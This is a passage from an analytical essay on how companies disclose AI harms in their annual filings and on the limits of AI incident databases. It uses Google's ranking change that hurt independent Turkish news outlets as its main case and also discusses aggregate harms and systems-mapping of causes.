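| Any AI harm | 25.5% | 20% | 33% |

Companies miss social system harms more often at every level, but the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then to 13. The researchers object that the seven domains combine very different things, so a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the whole information environment. This is a good reason to prefer the narrower types. Even so, the repository's boundaries partly determine the 2 percent figure, though not the direction of the difference.

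Whether the Turkish case counts as missed depends on one label. The researchers counted it as missed, but Alphabet's January 2024 filing mentioned intellectual property infringement, which they coded as the devaluation of skilled work. If they had put the search change under that type because copied articles were outranking the originals, it would have counted as covered, with no difference in the outlets' losses or Alphabet's filing.

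### Why companies leave out harms to society

Allmendinger and colleagues think companies' disclosures follow the risks to investors. Someone who suffers discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, sue or stop using the product, and any of these can cost the company money. Harms spread across society rarely give one person a claim. They found that companies missed 41 percent of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53 percent of those that harmed groups and 78 percent of those that harmed society as a whole.

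This explanation does not fully account for the social system harms. Only 63 of the 169 fell on society as a whole, yet companies missed nearly all of the 169, regardless of who was harmed. In Turkey, the people with a grievance were easy to find. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Independent media outlets in Turkey condemn Google's 'devastating' algorithm changes* names the eight outlets that signed an open letter. The broadcaster Halk TV began legal proceedings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish news outlets hit by Google algorithm change amid legal action*.

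Perhaps companies leave out such harms because they cannot tell when one has occurred. A carmaker knows that a crash is a harm and can investigate its cause. A search company changes its rankings often, and every change moves readers from some sites to others. Nobody has set a threshold at which lost traffic becomes damage to public debate, and when a newspaper closes, inflation, advertising and politics may have contributed along with search rankings.

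The study's data only partly support this explanation. Companies missed 62 of the 64 incidents of large-scale disinformation and surveillance, a category that includes political deepfakes and mass monitoring, which often have a clear pathway. Companies also disclose many risks without describing a pathway or a threshold. Alphabet has warned that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", and it could as easily have warned that ranking changes may reduce access to independent news. An unclear pathway helps explain why a company would not acknowledge a particular incident, but not why it would leave the whole type of risk out of its filings.

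Some incidents had both a clear pathway and obvious claimants and were still missed. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual filings before and after the accident mentioned no AI harm. The researchers suggest that one accident is too small to matter to investors in such a large company. The same could be true of a lawsuit by a Turkish broadcaster against Alphabet. The investor explanation therefore fits these cases better if it depends on the size of the likely cost as well as on whether a claimant exists.

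The study cannot settle the question, because it measured what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. Companies disclosed so few social system harms that comparing cases within that category would reveal little. Discrimination, privacy and employment incidents would be a better test, since companies disclosed a substantial share of them. Coders who had not seen the filings could record whether each incident had a clear pathway and whether anyone had a substantial legal claim. If claims matter more, the filings should include the cases with substantial claims even when the pathway is disputed.

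The remedy depends on whether the main obstacle is cost or an unclear pathway to harm. Allmendinger and colleagues want public authorities to fine companies for harms to society, which would turn those harms into financial risks. They also support "double materiality", under which companies must report their effects on people as well as the risks to investors. Fines should work if the main obstacle is cost. But an authority that wants to fine Google over Turkish news would still have to show what harm the ranking change caused, so an unclear pathway could protect the company from the fine too.

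### What incident counts cannot show

**How common a harm is.** Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. AI use also grew, and journalists paid more attention to AI. If incidents rose by half in a year when use tripled, incidents per use would have halved. The database has no figures for use, so nobody can calculate that rate from it.

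News coverage also distorts the mix of cases. When Hoffmann and Frase described the AI Incident Database in 2023, more than 99 percent of its reports were in English. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) linked 89 of 200 randomly sampled incidents to AI failures such as errors or bias. Hoffmann warns that the database does not necessarily reflect how common each kind of harm is, because journalists favour attention-grabbing events. For example, they are less likely to report on a scheduling program that gives café workers unpredictable hours than on a fatal robotaxi crash.

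An incident report describes what happened with the AI system and usually includes little about what would have happened without it. IPI has asked Google for traffic and ranking data that could help fill this gap in the Turkish case. Suppose independent outlets lost 70 percent of their search traffic while similar pro-government outlets lost 20 percent. Investigators would then need to explain the 50-point difference. If both groups lost 70 percent, the change would still have hurt the independent outlets, but it would be much harder to argue that Google had singled them out.

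Even the starting date is uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues date the incident to November 2024, Halk TV complains of an update in August 2024, and IPI's *Turkey*, a statement on Gazete Duvar's closure, describes declines since January 2025. Investigators would calculate different losses depending on which month they used as the baseline.

**Slow aggregate harms.** An aggregate harm is visible only across many people or events. Hoffmann gives the examples of students learning less because they rely on AI, and AI companions weakening relationships between people. Neither harm has an obvious date. The OECD definition allows a series of small incidents to add up to a serious one, but does not specify how many.

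Researchers can still find some of these harms by comparing large numbers of cases, as they did with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need. Hoffmann describes another example. In 2016 Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. An evaluation found that it led to about 70 police dispatches a day over the next six years. Officers then took longer to reach 911 callers and were less likely to make an arrest. This can happen even when the system works as intended. A caller who waited a few extra minutes would have had no reason to blame ShotSpotter, so the harm appeared only when researchers compared response times across many calls.

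People may also sense a problem before they can describe it as a harm. The Turkish outlets reported traffic losses with "no reasonable explanation" in Duvar English's *An open letter to protest Google's ‘destructive’ algorithm for independent news outlets*. Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert (2024), in *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*, argue that investigators who start with fixed categories can overlook such concerns. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people must feel a problem before they can state it. Complaints that fit no category are therefore worth recording, though investigators would still need a theory of harm to find out which are justified.

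### Mapping causes that interact

The outlets were in difficulty before the fall in traffic. Hayatsever and Erkoyun report that about 90 percent of Turkish media is under government influence, according to Reporters Without Borders, and that private companies are reluctant to advertise on independent sites. Those sites therefore depend heavily on income from Google. The same fall in traffic might have done much less damage to a newspaper with thousands of paying subscribers.

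In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that regulators rely too much on single chains of cause and effect. People and companies adapt to AI systems and to the rules about them, so harm can arise from these interactions even when no single part is faulty. He proposes mapping who is involved, what incentives they have and where effects feed back on one another. In Turkey, for example, a news outlet that loses readers may dismiss reporters, publish less original work and then fall further in the rankings.

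Such a map can help people find remedies they would miss by following a single chain. A regulator looking only at the ranking might order Google to reverse the change. A regulator using the wider map could also consider support for subscriptions, or a requirement to warn publishers before a major update. Paz adds that rules can shift a harm elsewhere instead of removing it, which someone following one chain could easily overlook.

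The drawback is that a map is harder to prove wrong. With six factors (search ranking, traffic, advertising income, the number of reporters, the amount of original work and government pressure), each could affect the other five, which makes 30 possible links. If each link can be positive, negative or absent, there are 3^30 possible maps, or about 206 trillion. If an outlet loses traffic but survives, someone can add a link from public sympathy to donations to explain why, and if it closes, they can point to inflation. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it cannot guide a decision about either.

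Paz accepts that the mapping is not meant to predict everything, and he recommends causal models and simulations to explore a rule's possible effects. A simulation can expose an unexpected side effect, but its results depend on the links its designer chose to include. Investigators can make the map testable by stating beforehand what evidence would count against each link. For example, if ranking drives traffic, an outlet's search visits should fall soon after its ranking drops, while visits from readers who type in its address should change much less. Publishers can check their own visits, but they need Google's ranking data to test the link properly.
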